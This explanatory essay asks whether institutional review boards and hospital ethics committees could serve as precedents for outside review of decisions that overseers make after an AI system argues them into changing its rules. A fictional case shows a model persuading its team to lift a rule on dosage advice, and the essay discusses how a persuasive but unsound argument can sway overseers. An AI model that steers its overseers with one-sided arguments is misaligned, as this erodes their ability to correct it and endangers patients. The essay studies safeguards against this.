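# Ethics committees and institutional review boards as precedents for reviewing decisions made after AI persuasion

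## What is external ethics review, and why consider it for people persuaded by an AI?

External review is the examination of a decision by people who did not make it and do not answer to those who did. Medicine has two forms of it for moral questions. Researchers in the United States need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), which many other countries call a research ethics committee, before they enrol people in most federally funded studies. And when doctors, patients and families disagree about what should happen in a patient's care, they can ask a standing hospital ethics committee for advice. Both institutions have decades of practice, good and bad, that can inform whether an outside body could check a decision by the people in charge of an AI system after the system persuades them to make it.

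Ethics committees and IRBs vary in how external they are. Most IRBs belong to universities and review the work of the university's own researchers. The federal regulation that governs them, known as the Common Rule because many agencies share it, requires a board to have at least five members, only one of whom must have no tie to the institution. Independent IRBs review a growing share of drug research. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, defines these as boards outside any institution that conducts or sponsors research.

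### Boards that bind and committees that advise

An IRB can veto a study. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the board may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. Officials of the university or hospital may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't.

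Hospital ethics committees mostly work through ethics consultation, which helps people who are uncertain or in conflict about values in a patient's care. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the consultants' professional society, describes it in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* as a service that an individual or group provides in response to questions from patients, relatives, staff or others involved. The consultants advise only when someone asks, and the decision ordinarily stays with the people who had it before.

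This difference matters a good deal for AI oversight, though that is an inference and no medical source says so. A binding board can stop a person whom an AI system has wrongly persuaded, whereas an adviser can only offer a second opinion, which the person will weigh using judgement the system's argument has already influenced.

### Where the two institutions came from

IRBs owe their legal standing to the scandal over a study of untreated syphilis in Black men, which the US Public Health Service began in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study initially involved 600 men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance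 for taking part. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. In 1972 the Associated Press published what a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, had disclosed about the study. A government panel called it "ethically unjustified", and officials announced its end that November.

After hearings on Tuskegee and other research abuses, Congress passed the National Research Act by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House. President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974. The Act required an IRB at any organisation that applied to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (the forerunner of HHS) for money to do research on human subjects. Accounts differ on what other research it covered. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, an essay by Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, says it covered all research that the federal government funded or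 conducted. Alexander Capron, a bioethicist who replied beneath the essay, calls that a mistake and says the Act applied only to the one department, which is also how GAO describes it. Coverage widened in 1991, when a group of federal agencies adopted the Common Rule.

Many research institutions already ran review boards by 1974, and researchers preferred local review to review directed from Washington, so the Act made the existing practice compulsory and left it largely in the institutions' hands. The Act also set up a national commission to work out principles for research. The commission's *Belmont Report* of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and increasing benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. IRB members therefore judge a study against criteria that others wrote beforehand.

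Around 1960, Belding Scribner, a physician in Seattle, developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that a kidney machine could clean the blood repeatedly through the same site. The treatment could keep alive patients who would otherwise soon have died of kidney failure, but Swedish Hospital had far fewer places than candidates. From the summer of 1961, seven people chose who would be treated from among the patients doctors had judged medically suitable. This group, usually counted as the first hospital ethics committee, consisted of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

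Shana Alexander (1962), who reported on them for LIFE magazine, quotes one of the doctors who briefed them as saying "there were no guidelines, they were on their own". They decided to consider factors including income, net worth, education, marital status and future potential. In a discussion that Alexander pieced together from the members' memories, the surgeon takes one man's church work as a sign of moral strength, and the labour leader compares two women's chances of remarrying if their husbands die. The public reacted fiercely. Critics said that the members were grading people by social worth, and the group became known as the "God Committee".

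Sources disagree about who appointed the members. Alexander and University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* name the county medical society, while Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, names Scribner. On either account, doctors chose the people who would make the decision in their place. The members understood this role, and the minister told Alexander that the committee existed to protect the medical men from highly emotional situations.

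Looking back after three decades, the Los Angeles Times (1991) called the Seattle group a forerunner of hospital ethics committees, but noted that these committees no longer made final decisions about who lives. A different sort of case brought them into ordinary hospitals. In April 1975, Karen Quinlan, aged 21, lost consciousness and never regained it. Her parents eventually asked for her respirator to be withdrawn, but her doctors and the hospital's administrators refused because they considered this euthanasia.

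The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the family in *In Re Quinlan* (1976) and set out a procedure for withdrawing Quinlan's respirator. If her guardian and family agreed, and her doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", the doctors were to consult the hospital's ethics committee. If the committee agreed about her prospects, the doctors could withdraw the respirator, and nobody involved would face civil or criminal liability. The justices took the idea from an article by Karen Teel, a paediatrician, who had described existing committees as mainly advisory. But they made the committee's agreement a condition of legal protection. Although it was called an ethics committee, they asked it only about her medical prognosis and settled the moral issue themselves.

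They liked that a committee would share responsibility for the decision, which they compared to several judges hearing an appeal. They also thought that a committee would screen out a case "contaminated by less than worthy motivations of family or physician". This second reason is the closest that the origins of either institution come to the AI problem, because in both cases an outsider reviews a decision that may have been made with distorted judgement, whether or not the people who made it know it.

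Aulisio puts the share of US hospitals with an ethics committee at about 1 per cent in the early 1980s, over 60 per cent by the end of that decade and over 90 per cent by the late 1990s. Committees spread partly because paediatricians and hospitals offered them as an alternative to government investigation during a national dispute over the treatment of severely impaired newborns. The main hospital accreditation body also contributed when it began in 1992 to require some mechanism for handling ethical issues. Aulisio thinks all of this happened because new technology had created choices that medical science could not settle, and people who did not share values had to make those choices quickly.

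Those conditions also hold for AI oversight. Unlike the technologies in the medical cases, though, an AI can argue its own case to the people who oversee it.

### The persuasion problem

An overseer is a person with authority to correct, restrict or approve what an AI system does. If the system gives its overseers a moral argument for changing one of its rules and they accept it, the result is a persuaded decision.

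An AI's argument for changing a rule may be sound. People write rules before they have met the hard cases, and a system that deals with thousands of users might notice a harm before anyone else does. But the argument may also rest on a mistake, or omit awkward facts and appeal to the listener's pity, and be just as convincing. AI systems can already change people's minds in controlled experiments. The usual safeguard is to wait overnight and see whether the argument is still convincing. A bad argument can pass this test if it is persuasive enough, because the overseer keeps reasoning from the premises the system supplied.

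Suppose overseers hear 100 such arguments, 50 sound and 50 unsound, and find 80% of each kind convincing. They will accept 40 sound arguments and 40 unsound ones, so an argument that convinces them is still only 50% likely to be sound, the same as before they heard it. Real people presumably do better than this on most arguments, but they cannot tell how much better from how convinced they feel, and the margin may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

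Overseers could refuse on principle to change any rule in response to an AI system's argument. That would defeat manipulation, but it would also reject the 40 sound arguments.

In a fictional example, a company runs a model that answers questions from people who care for seriously ill relatives at home. One rule forbids the model to give these carers dosage information. The model argues to the team responsible that this rule leaves patients in pain, because carers who cannot reach a nurse at night give too little medicine, or none, for fear of giving too much. The team members discuss it, agree, and vote to lift the rule.

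Everyone on that team means well, and nobody has bribed or threatened them. Patients may really be in pain because of a badly drafted rule. But the model's argument may have left out carers who would misread a decimal point, or people who would only pretend to be carers, and the team would be just as confident if it had.

External review of decisions made after AI persuasion rests on the hope that an outside reviewer, who has not sat through the conversation and has no vote to defend, might ask for the missing facts. So far the case for it is by analogy, since nobody designed IRBs or hospital ethics committees for this purpose. It also assumes that the reviewers would not be persuaded by the same argument.

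### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a bad change or block a good one. In the dosage case, approving a bad change could lead a carer to give a fatal overdose on the model's instructions, while blocking a good one would leave patients in pain that the company could have helped relieve. Reviewers who worry about blame have a reason to lean towards refusal, because an overdose would probably be an identifiable event with a known victim, while continued pain at home would seem normal and go unreported.

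In the made-up example, the overseers accepted 80 changes, half of them good. Suppose a board then approves 36 of the 40 good changes and 12 of the 40 bad ones. Three quarters of the 48 changes that take effect are good, but four good changes are lost and 12 bad ones still get through. Review helps only to the extent that reviewers approve good changes more readily than bad ones. A board that approved everything, or refused cases at random, would leave the share of good changes at half.

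IRBs and hospital ethics committees arose in response to opposite errors. Congress required IRBs because researchers had done things to people that someone should have stopped. The *Quinlan* court turned to an ethics committee because doctors, partly from fear of the law, would not do something the court held the family had a right to. A designer who borrows from both should know which error each was meant to prevent.

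It is hard to establish how often either institution makes either error. GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect the people in studies, in part because no validated measure exists. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it falls under four tests, the first three of which are consistency, willingness to refuse and independence. Consistency matters because if two boards give opposite verdicts on the same proposal, at least one is wrong, and the outcome depends on which board reviews it. Willingness to refuse matters because a board may be rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without any scrutiny that could have led to refusal or change. Independence matters because a reviewer may be captured, which means that their judgement serves those under review because of pay, employment, loyalty or reliance on their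 information.

The last test is speed. A board in effect blocks a good change while it deliberates, and if the model in the dosage case is right, every week of review is another week of avoidable pain. The *Quinlan* justices also had delay in mind when they declined to make families and doctors go to court for each such decision, a requirement they called "impossibly cumbersome".

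## How does a research review board reach a decision?

An IRB judges a written plan against a list of criteria in the Common Rule. For example, an invented study raises the same question as the dosage case. A nurse researcher at a university hospital wants to know whether relatives caring for dying patients at home can safely give an extra dose of morphine at night without phoning a nurse first. She has a federal grant. She plans to give a card listing doses to half the families, chosen at random, while the other half continue to phone.

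She has to satisfy the rules in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Federal agencies last overhauled them in 2017, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) treats that revision as the law in force. The rules may change again. In June 2026, HHS announced a programme to speed up clinical trials. Its plans include roundtables on IRB reform, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), but most of the programme is still only proposed.

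### Three routes through the board

The nurse sends the IRB's office the consent form and a protocol, which sets out what she will do and to whom. Staff check that the file is complete, and someone decides how much review the study needs.

Some studies are exempt from needing the board's approval, and the nurse's would be if she only wanted to send carers an anonymous survey about how often they hold back a dose. The exemptions also cover most research on ordinary teaching methods and many food taste tests. Researchers have an interest in finding their own work exempt, and GAO cites federal guidance that someone else who knows the regulations well should decide. If the survey recorded names and carers' answers could get them into legal trouble, the board would still have to check how the nurse planned to keep the answers private.

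A board can use expedited review for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and appear on HHS's published list, and for minor changes to already approved studies. Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination. The chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can do the review without a meeting.

Under section 110 of HHS's text, an expedited reviewer may approve a study or require changes to it, but she may not disapprove it. If she thinks it should not go ahead, she has to bring it to a full meeting. This limit stops a single member from blocking a project she happens to dislike, and it makes sense for such low-risk studies because wrongly approving one usually does little harm.

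The same limit could be dangerous in a review of AI persuasion, though this is an inference from the rule. If a company let one reviewer handle rule changes that looked minor, a reviewer convinced by the model's argument could approve a change alone, while an unconvinced reviewer could only refer it to colleagues. A company worried about persuasion would probably want to let one doubtful reviewer hold a change back and require a meeting to approve it.

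### The meeting and the criteria

Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, so the nurse's study goes to the full board. Many boards assign one or two members, known as primary reviewers, to read the file closely and open the discussion. The Common Rule does not require this practice.

Section 107 requires the board to have at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not, as well as the one member from outside the institution. A board that regularly reviews research on people who are easy to pressure, such as patients with impaired judgement, must consider including someone who has worked with them. The board can invite a specialist in end-of-life care to advise on the morphine study, but the specialist may not vote.

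A member with a conflicting interest, such as a colleague who is working on the study, may give the board information but must otherwise stay out of the review. But *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011), an interview study of people who run or sit on IRBs, found that members with conflicts sometimes joined the discussion or voted, and that members frequently judged for themselves whether to step aside.

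Under section 108, a meeting is valid only if a majority of the members attend, including at least one non-scientist. A majority of those present must then vote for the study. On a five-member board, three people can therefore hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study. The outside member does not have to attend, so a board could lawfully approve the morphine study when everyone present has ties to the hospital.

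Members vote on whether the study meets the criteria in section 111. It has to meet all of those that apply.

| Criterion | A question it raises about the morphine study |
|---|---|
| The design keeps risks to subjects as low as it can | Could the pharmacy limit how many doses are in the house? |
| Risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge | Do calmer nights, and an answer that may help others, justify the chance of an overdose? |
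| The selection of subjects is fair | Is the nurse recruiting mainly families who cannot pay for night care? |
| The researcher will seek informed consent | Does the patient, or whoever can legally decide for the patient, understand the danger? |
| There is a record of consent, or a proper waiver of one | Who signs the form? |
| Someone will monitor the data for safety, where appropriate | Would anyone notice early enough if patients were coming to harm? |
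| The plan protects privacy, where appropriate | Who will see the record of a carer's mistakes? |
| Vulnerable subjects have additional safeguards | What happens if a patient becomes too confused to object? |

These criteria leave a great deal to judgement. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that if ethical principles alone could settle hard cases, one well-trained person could apply them and a committee would be unnecessary. He also thinks people misunderstand the board's first job, which he says is to decide whether a study's balance of risk and benefit is good enough for the researcher to offer people a place in it. Those people can then decide for themselves whether to join.

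When a board weighs a study's risks against its benefits, it should not count as risks the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. Suppose the morphine study succeeds and health services use the result to justify getting rid of their night nurses. The board may not hold that prospect against the study. It may, however, count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour, so it can consider the distant benefits of applying the findings but not the distant harms.

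There is a reasonable case for this restriction, since without it IRB members could block research because they disliked the policies it might support. But a board that reviewed changes to an AI model's rules could not work under the same restriction, because it would mostly have to judge long-range effects. If the company in the dosage case lifts its rule, the benefits and harms fall on patients whose carers later ask the model about a dose, and none of those people is a research subject.

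### How members persuade each other

Members still have to get from a list of criteria to a vote. *Behind Closed Doors*, by the sociologist Laura Stark, combines a history of the rules with first-hand observation of meetings. Stark followed three boards for a year, sat in on their full meetings, recorded most of them and interviewed most of the members.

*The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012), a summary for people who work in research ethics, reports that board members typically began with serious disagreements about a study but almost always ended with a unanimous vote. A board of ten was more likely to report a vote of 10 to 0 than one of 6 to 4. Stark, who heard the members' arguments, concluded that they were not approving studies without scrutiny, though a critic who saw only the vote totals might think so.

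She found that members backed their opinions in three ways, which she calls "warrants for expertise". They cited facts, such as a failure rate in a recent article; personal experience, such as a member's comment that his father would not understand the consent form; or professional experience, such as how people in their own research had reacted. Opinions backed by professional experience tended to prevail.

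When reviewing the morphine study, the other members might side with a doctor who has sent hundreds of patients home with the drug over a retired teacher whose father once misread a label. Although the doctor knows more about morphine, the teacher may know more about what happens at night in a home with no nurse, which is what the study is about. If the others defer to the doctor, ten votes may rest largely on one person's judgement. Stark's observations are good evidence that the debates were real, but they cannot show that members were right to change their minds. She also describes the three boards as unusually open to being studied, so other boards may deliberate less well.

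Rosenfeld makes a related complaint, that a few members often dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. He suggests that boards regularly ask their members whether they feel heard. An attendance list can't show whether anyone listened to a non-scientist who was present.

Stark's book also describes members judging a researcher's character from the documents and relying on their own board's earlier decisions. Members cannot watch the research being done, so they want some sign that the researcher is careful, but a tidy application is weak evidence of that. Treating similar studies alike is fairer and quicker, but an old decision may have been a bad one. Rosenfeld wants boards to compare their decisions with earlier ones and explain any differences, and he warns that inappropriate consistency is as troubling as arbitrary inconsistency. He also reports that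 worries about privacy and liability have led boards to keep minimal minutes, which make poor precedents. A new board for AI decisions would have no precedents to consult.

Board members do not always recognise how much discretion they have. *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman, 2011) reports two-hour telephone interviews with 46 people from 34 institutions, many of whom thought that their boards had little or no power because they were "merely following the regulations". Klitzman replies that boards interpret the same regulations differently, so they must be exercising judgement. He thinks that these differences may owe more to the boards' histories and personalities than to the values of their communities. For example, a federal office may once have audited a board or shut it down, or one board's chair may be "nitpicky" and another's "user-friendly".

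One administrator argued that her board was fair because it could not punish a doctor for rudeness by putting him on the July agenda. Klitzman points out that this may not be what researchers were complaining about. Her answer also shows that reviewers who think they only apply rules have little reason to ask what else is influencing them. That would be a bad trait in someone whose job was to catch the effects of persuasion.

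These accounts are self-reports, mostly from people in charge. Of the 46 people, 39 were chairs, directors or administrators, and only one was a non-scientific or outside member.

### The letter and what follows it

The board must tell the nurse and the hospital in writing whether it approves the study, refuses it or wants changes. In this case it might ask her to simplify the dosing card, add a phone call to each family the next morning and rewrite the consent form. Boards pay a lot of attention to consent forms, and one member told Klitzman of having been "amazed" at how many the board sent back. A chair whose board handled mostly low-risk social science said the board had never used its power to forbid a study, and described its work as helping researchers through the federal rules.

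If the board refuses the study, section 109 requires it to give its reasons and let the nurse respond, in person or in writing. She cannot appeal within the hospital, because section 112 bars its officials from approving the study anyway. Klitzman notes that there is no external appeals process either, and thinks this leaves more room for subjective decisions. The bar on officials is still one of the more useful features for AI oversight, because a similar rule would stop a company's managers from overruling a board when they are under pressure to release a change.

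A board has to explain a refusal more fully than an approval. It must give reasons for refusing a study, and its minutes must record the basis for any changes it requires. An expedited reviewer must also give written reasons for finding that a study on HHS's list poses more than minimal risk, as must a board that keeps re-reviewing a study when the rule no longer requires it. When a board approves a study, the minutes must show the votes and summarise any disputed issues, and the board must document its grounds if it waives consent, but it does not otherwise have to explain why it found the study acceptable. This arrangement protects researchers from arbitrary treatment, but for a decision made after AI persuasion, the reasons for saying yes most need checking.

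After approving the morphine study, the board must review it again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. Studies that went through expedited review generally don't need this yearly review unless the board decides otherwise. The nurse may not change the dosing card without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard to a patient, and the board must be told promptly about unexpected problems that put people at risk. The board can send someone to watch her obtain consent. It also needs a procedure for deciding which studies need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has been changed.

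Section 113 lets the board suspend or end its approval if the nurse does not follow the board's requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the nurse, hospital officials and the head of the agency concerned. But Rosenfeld says the board's review may be the step furthest from the daily conduct of research, where the harm happens. In practice, the board learns much of what it knows from the nurse.

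An AI company could adopt this kind of monitoring fairly easily. It could record its model's answers to carers about doses and restore the old rule within minutes if those answers looked dangerous, but the records would not show what the carers then did.

### What makes the job manageable

An IRB reviews a written protocol against a fixed list of criteria, to protect an identifiable group of people, before the study begins. A decision made after AI persuasion would lack some of these features, although this comparison is an inference and not from the literature on IRBs.

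When the team in the dosage case votes to lift the rule, its only written record may be a transcript of the conversation and a one-line change. The transcript contains the model's case for the change, but it may not include what the nurse had to supply, such as how many people could be affected, what might go wrong, and who will watch for trouble. The company could require the team to write down this information before any change takes effect. This would be worth doing even without a board, because it might well make the team think of the carer who misreads a decimal point.

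The lack of agreed criteria is much harder to fix. The nurse's board does not have to decide whether consent matters, because other people settled that before she applied. A company could write its own criteria, starting with the existing rules for its model, but the model's argument is that one of those rules is wrong. It is as if the nurse had asked her board to remove informed consent from the Common Rule. A board can waive consent for a particular study under set conditions, but it has no authority to rewrite the regulation and no criteria for deciding whether somebody should. Without criteria, people reviewing a decision made after AI persuasion would be in much the same position as the Seattle committee.

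The people at risk are also harder to identify. The nurse can list the families in her study, but the company cannot list in advance everyone the dosage rule protects or ask for their consent. In research, consent provides a second check, because a family that distrusts the dosing card can decline to join even if the board has misjudged the danger. A patient whose son quietly asks a chatbot about morphine has no such opportunity, so the AI board's mistakes would directly affect people who never knew there had been a decision.

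The timing of review is easier to copy. The nurse's hospital must certify to her funder that the board has approved the study, and she may not begin until the funder has received the certification. A company could likewise hold a rule change until its reviewers had finished. It would lose this advantage if an overseer could give approval immediately, for instance by letting a model take an action it had just argued for. The reviewers would then be judging an action that had already been taken, and the overseer would have a reason to defend it.

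## How does hospital ethics consultation work, and does it change what happens?

Ethics consultants usually can't hold up a decision until they finish their review, as an IRB can with a study, because the patient is already in the hospital and someone has to decide on care soon. The draft of *Core Competencies 3rd edition*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), ties case consultation to the care of a specific patient "in real-time".

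Hospitals organise ethics consultation in different ways. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, described its method in unusual detail in a primer, *Ethics Consultation*, by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues. The method is called CASES, after its five steps: clarify the request, assemble the relevant information, synthesize it, explain the synthesis, and support the consultation process. The VA's health care arm, the Veterans Health Administration, put the same steps into its official handbook (VHA 2009).

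### One case through the five steps

The primer gives the example of a patient on a ventilator who cannot make his own decisions. His surrogate, the person with authority to decide for him, asks the team to stop the machine. The team wants to continue because he might regain the ability to breathe. The dispute is much like the one in *Quinlan*, except that nobody has gone to court. To illustrate the VA's actual procedure, this section adds two fictional details: the patient is a retired bus driver, and the surrogate is his daughter.

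In its patient pamphlet *Not sure what to do?* (2023), the VA promises that anyone can ask for a free consultation. In this case the doctors ask, but if a nurse had asked, the attending physician (the doctor in charge) could not have blocked the request. The consultant must tell the attending physician before visiting the patient, partly as a courtesy and partly in case there is a medical reason to wait. The daughter can refuse to take part.

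The consultant first checks that the dispute is about values. She would pass a question about lawsuits to the lawyers and an accusation of misconduct to the compliance office. Then she writes the ethics question in a standard form: Given the conflict between the daughter's right to decide for her father and the team's duty to act in his best interests, is it ethically justifiable to withdraw the ventilator? Fox and colleagues think writing this question can be the hardest and most important part of a consultation, since a badly framed question can derail the rest. They also forbid quick, informal advice about a particular patient, because the person asking may have left out facts or got them wrong.

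Next she collects the medical facts, the preferences and interests of the patient and everyone else involved, and any relevant ethics codes, earlier cases, law and scholarship. She reads the health record herself. She visits the bus driver even if he cannot respond, because she might notice that he is in distress or that he seems to enjoy the television. She interviews the daughter, the doctors and the nurses. If he once signed a document about the treatment he would want, she reads it herself rather than relying on someone's description.

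The consultant also has to watch for opinions that sound like facts. In the primer's example, a kidney specialist calls dialysis "futile". The specialist may mean that dialysis would not work safely, or that it would work but the patient's life is too impaired for it to be worthwhile. When the team says that the bus driver might breathe on his own, she should ask how likely that is and whether the estimate comes from data or a general impression. Fox and colleagues warn that people tend to give the most weight to whatever they heard first, and suggest deliberately considering the opposite of one's first impression.

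This is probably the most useful part of CASES for reviewing a decision made after AI persuasion, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. The team in the dosage case got its account of patients in pain from the model. A consultant who followed these instructions would ask carers, night nurses and pharmacists for their own accounts. She would also check which questions the model had actually refused to answer and spend some time on the arguments for keeping the rule.

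In the third step, she decides whether to bring everyone together. The primer advises against doing this automatically, because meetings take time to arrange, families can find a room full of staff intimidating, and claims are hard to check on the spot. If she holds a meeting, she should make sure the daughter gets as much chance to speak as the doctors. She might ask the doctors to replace a word like "rare" with a number, such as 1 in 100.

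She then works through the arguments on each side and establishes whose decision it is. According to the primer, a surprising number of consultations need no more than that. Doctors decide which treatments are medically acceptable, but a patient, or a surrogate who follows the patient's wishes, may refuse any of them. So the bus driver's daughter can refuse the ventilator if he would have refused it.

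If the doctors still wouldn't stop the machine, the consultant could not overrule them, but she should take the matter to someone who could, such as the chief of their service. The primer gives the example of a doctor who insists on giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it.

In the last two steps, the consultant explains the result to everyone involved, writes it up in the patient's record and her service's files, and follows up later. She also looks for wider causes, since a recurring quarrel on one ward may be due to a bad policy. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) requires her to re-examine her original question once she has the facts, and to record her ethical analysis whatever its conclusion.

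### What most hospitals do

Many hospitals fall well short of the CASES standard. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best national evidence. It is based on a stratified random sample of 600 general hospitals, 77.1% of which took part between March 2017 and September 2018. The researchers tried to reach the person most involved in ethics consultation at each hospital, and repeated some questions from a 1999–2000 survey.

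| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Case consultations a year, estimated | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| People who performed them, estimated | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Median case consultations per service | 3 | 3 |
| Practitioners with a bioethics fellowship or degree | 5% | 8.0% |
| Cases in which the service recommended a single best course | 46% | 46.3% |
| Services that require notice to the attending physician | 76% | 55.1% |
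| Services that require notice to the patient or surrogate | 59% | 25.3% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28.0% | 19.1% |

The number of consultations nearly doubled while the median stayed at three, because almost all the growth happened in hospitals with at least 400 beds. Hospitals with 500 beds or more averaged 74.5 cases in the year, and those with under 100 beds averaged 1.7. Of all services, 14.0% had no cases. Since the median number of people doing consultations at a hospital was seven, many practitioners must get very little practice. Their training was also limited. The small rise in practitioners with a fellowship or degree was not statistically significant, and 41.3% had learned the work without formal supervision.

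Fox (2016) warned in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that the academics who design improvements mostly work in large teaching hospitals, while most US hospitals are small. A new board for AI decisions might be more like a small hospital's ethics service, with a few hard cases a year and little chance to learn from them.

A small team now generally handles ethics consultations in 65.1% of hospitals, an individual in 18.6%, and the full committee in 16.3%. Doctors and nurses make up nearly half of the people involved, and lay people 4.1%. By contrast, six of the seven members of the Seattle committee came from outside medicine.

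Consultants also hear more from staff than from families. Fox and colleagues found that 91.2% of services often or always spoke one-on-one with clinical staff, but only 70.0% did so with patients or relatives, and 63.1% often or always saw the patient in person. Similarly, 67.2% often or always held group meetings that included staff, compared with 45.7% for meetings that included family. In most hospitals, the service's rules would not have given the bus driver's daughter a right to know that a consultation was happening. A reviewer of AI decisions could likewise end up talking mostly to the overseers because they are on site.

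On average, the services recommended a single best course in 46.3% of cases, described a range of acceptable ones in 49.6%, and made no recommendation in the rest. A range is often the honest answer. But if it includes the change that an AI system has persuaded an overseer to accept, it gives the overseer no reason to reconsider.

These figures come from people describing their own service, presumably from memory, so they may be flattering. They are also getting old, but *Klinische Ethikberatung*, an Austrian overview (Masel, Faihs and colleagues, 2025), still gives 68,000 as the current American total and puts that at about 0.16% of hospital admissions.

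### Does the advice change anything?

Masel and colleagues also report that clinicians carried out consultants' recommendations in 89.7% to 100% of cases. These rates may overstate the consultants' influence, because a consultant who always recommended what the doctors already wanted would score 100%.

Some staff suspect this. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) surveyed doctors, nurses and other clinicians at the University of California San Diego's hospitals. Among those who answered the question, 92.6% of doctors but only 73.2% of nurses believed that the treating team had acted on the consultant's recommendations. One nurse wrote that "Ethics just rubberstamps for the doctors." At most about one in ten of the staff who received the survey replied, so we can't infer from it how common this view is, but the results suggest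 that people lower in the hierarchy see the service differently.

A randomised trial is better evidence, because it shows what happens to similar patients without a consultation. Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known one in JAMA in 2003. According to *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a systematic review, the trial covered patients with conflicts over treatment in seven US hospitals. The teams of 276 patients were offered a consultation, while 270 patients had usual care. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent less time in hospital and in intensive care, and had received less life-supporting treatment.

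Andereck and colleagues (2014) tested ethics consultation that began without waiting for a conflict. Their trial enrolled 384 adults at one hospital who had been in intensive care for at least five days (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical ethics consultations*). An ethicist assessed the capacity and preferences of the 174 patients in the intervention group, helped their surrogates with decisions, and followed the patients until discharge (*Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*). The other 210 received usual care. Andereck and colleagues did not find a significant reduction in length of stay. One plausible reason is that many of these patients had no dispute for the ethicist to settle.

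A smaller trial in Taiwan found larger effects. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomly assigned 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units to ethics consultation or usual care. Measured from when the dispute or uncertainty arose, the median hospital stay was 7 days with consultation and 21 without. Death rates did not differ significantly. The researchers recorded a consensus on the goal of care for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group and 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group.

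The consensus result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers defined consensus differently in each group. In the usual-care group, the family and the health care team had to agree, but in the consultation group, someone only had to follow one of the options the consultant had suggested. A family that gave in unhappily could therefore count as part of a consensus only in the consultation group. The researchers also asked only staff whether there had been consensus.

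Pooled results suggest that ethics consultation modestly shortens intensive care. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of earlier reviews, reports an average reduction of 1.21 days (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 2.25) and no effect on mortality. It also cites a separate analysis of interventions to help surrogates decide, including ethics consultation. In that analysis, patients who died spent 2.11 fewer days in intensive care with these interventions, but there was no clear difference across all patients. Bell and colleagues found 48 studies of consultation outcomes and concluded that the studies varied considerably in what the consultants did and what the researchers measured.

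Even if consultation does save a day or so, that is poor evidence that the moral advice was right. Imagine two dying men whose families want treatment to continue while the doctors want to stop. One man had told his wife that he would hate to die on a machine, and the consultant helps her act on that. The other had said that he wanted every possible day, and the consultant pressures his family until they agree to stop. If both men die four days sooner as a result, a trial that counts days would record two equal successes. The same trial would record a failure if a third consultant learned that her patient wanted every possible day and persuaded the doctors to continue treatment.

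The similar death rates don't settle this either, because they don't measure whether people died the way they wanted. Chen and colleagues note that no study had reported an instrument for measuring "ethicality", meaning how far a decision meets ethical standards. They also doubt satisfaction scores, because a doctor may be satisfied simply because the consultant agreed with him. An AI company should expect the same problem, since persuaded overseers would probably be happiest with a board that approved their decision quickly, whether or not the decision was good.

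### Texas: a committee whose answer has legal force

In Texas, an ethics committee can do more than advise when a doctor refuses treatment that a patient or family wants, often life support. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 (section 166.046 of the state's Health and Safety Code), an ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. During the review, the doctor may not sit on the committee and the hospital must continue life-sustaining treatment.

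If the committee sides with the doctor and the family objects, the doctor must make a reasonable effort to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide the treatment. If no one has accepted the patient by a deadline, the hospital may withdraw life support. Staff who followed the procedure are protected from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. The family can ask a judge for more time, but under this section the judge may grant it only if a willing provider is likely to be found, and does not decide whether the committee was right.

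The original law gave families 48 hours' notice of the committee's meeting and 10 days to find another provider after its written decision. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 lengthened these periods to 7 and 25 days. They limited the procedure to patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. They also barred committees from judging a patient's quality of life and directed them to consider factors such as whether the treatment would merely prolong dying or cause severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh.

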